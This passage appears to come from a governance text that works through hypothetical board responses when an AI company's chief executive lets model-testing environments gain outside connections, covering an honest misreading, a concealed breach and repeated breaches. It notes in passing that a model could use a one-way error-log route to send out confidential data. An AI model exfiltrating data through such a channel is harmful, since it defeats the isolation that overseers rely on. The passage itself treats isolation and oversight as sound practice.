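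In her last report, the chief executive had in good faith interpreted "contact" as a connection through which a model could send a request and receive a reply. The error logs travelled only one way, so they fell outside that interpretation. The committee had accepted it and cannot now call the connection a breach. The board accepted a poor interpretation, since a model could use a one-way route to send out confidential data. The directors rewrite the limit to cover traffic in either direction, ask for monthly scans until the autumn, and leave her pay unchanged.

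If she had never filed that interpretation, the committee would have to judge it from scratch. The committee would probably reject it and record a breach, because anyone thinking about leaks would have seen the danger. Closer monitoring would still be enough for a first mistake that she had reported promptly.

**A concealed breach.** Suppose instead that she hears about the connection on 3 March but tells the committee on 5 March that every environment stayed isolated throughout the quarter. In April, an employee tells a director about the connection. The technical danger was the same, but the directors can no longer rely on anything she has reported. They hire an outside examiner to check her earlier reports, and they halt any test whose safety only she has vouched for.

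If the examiner confirms that she knew, the board should dismiss her and cancel her bonus and unearned shares as far as her contract allows. It should hear her side first, since a subordinate may have told her that the report was mistaken. Before announcing the decision, it should have a successor ready, along with a short written account of what she knew on 3 March and what she told the committee two days later, so that any employees who object understand the reasons for the decision.

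In the last version, this is the third such connection in nine months. She reported each one within 24 hours, but her corrections have not prevented further breaches. The board asked for monthly scans after the first breach. After the second, it stopped her from approving new connections without a check by someone outside the project. Now it halts testing in all environments of this type until an outside examiner finds the cause, and it withholds part of her bonus.

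The directors should also ask whether the executive has had the means to comply. If engineers cannot diagnose crashes without those logs, they will keep opening connections whatever she tells them, and the company may need an isolated server. If she asked for the money to build one and the board refused, the board is partly responsible for the failure. If she has the server and the staff and a fourth connection appears, the board should replace her, even though she has never misled it.
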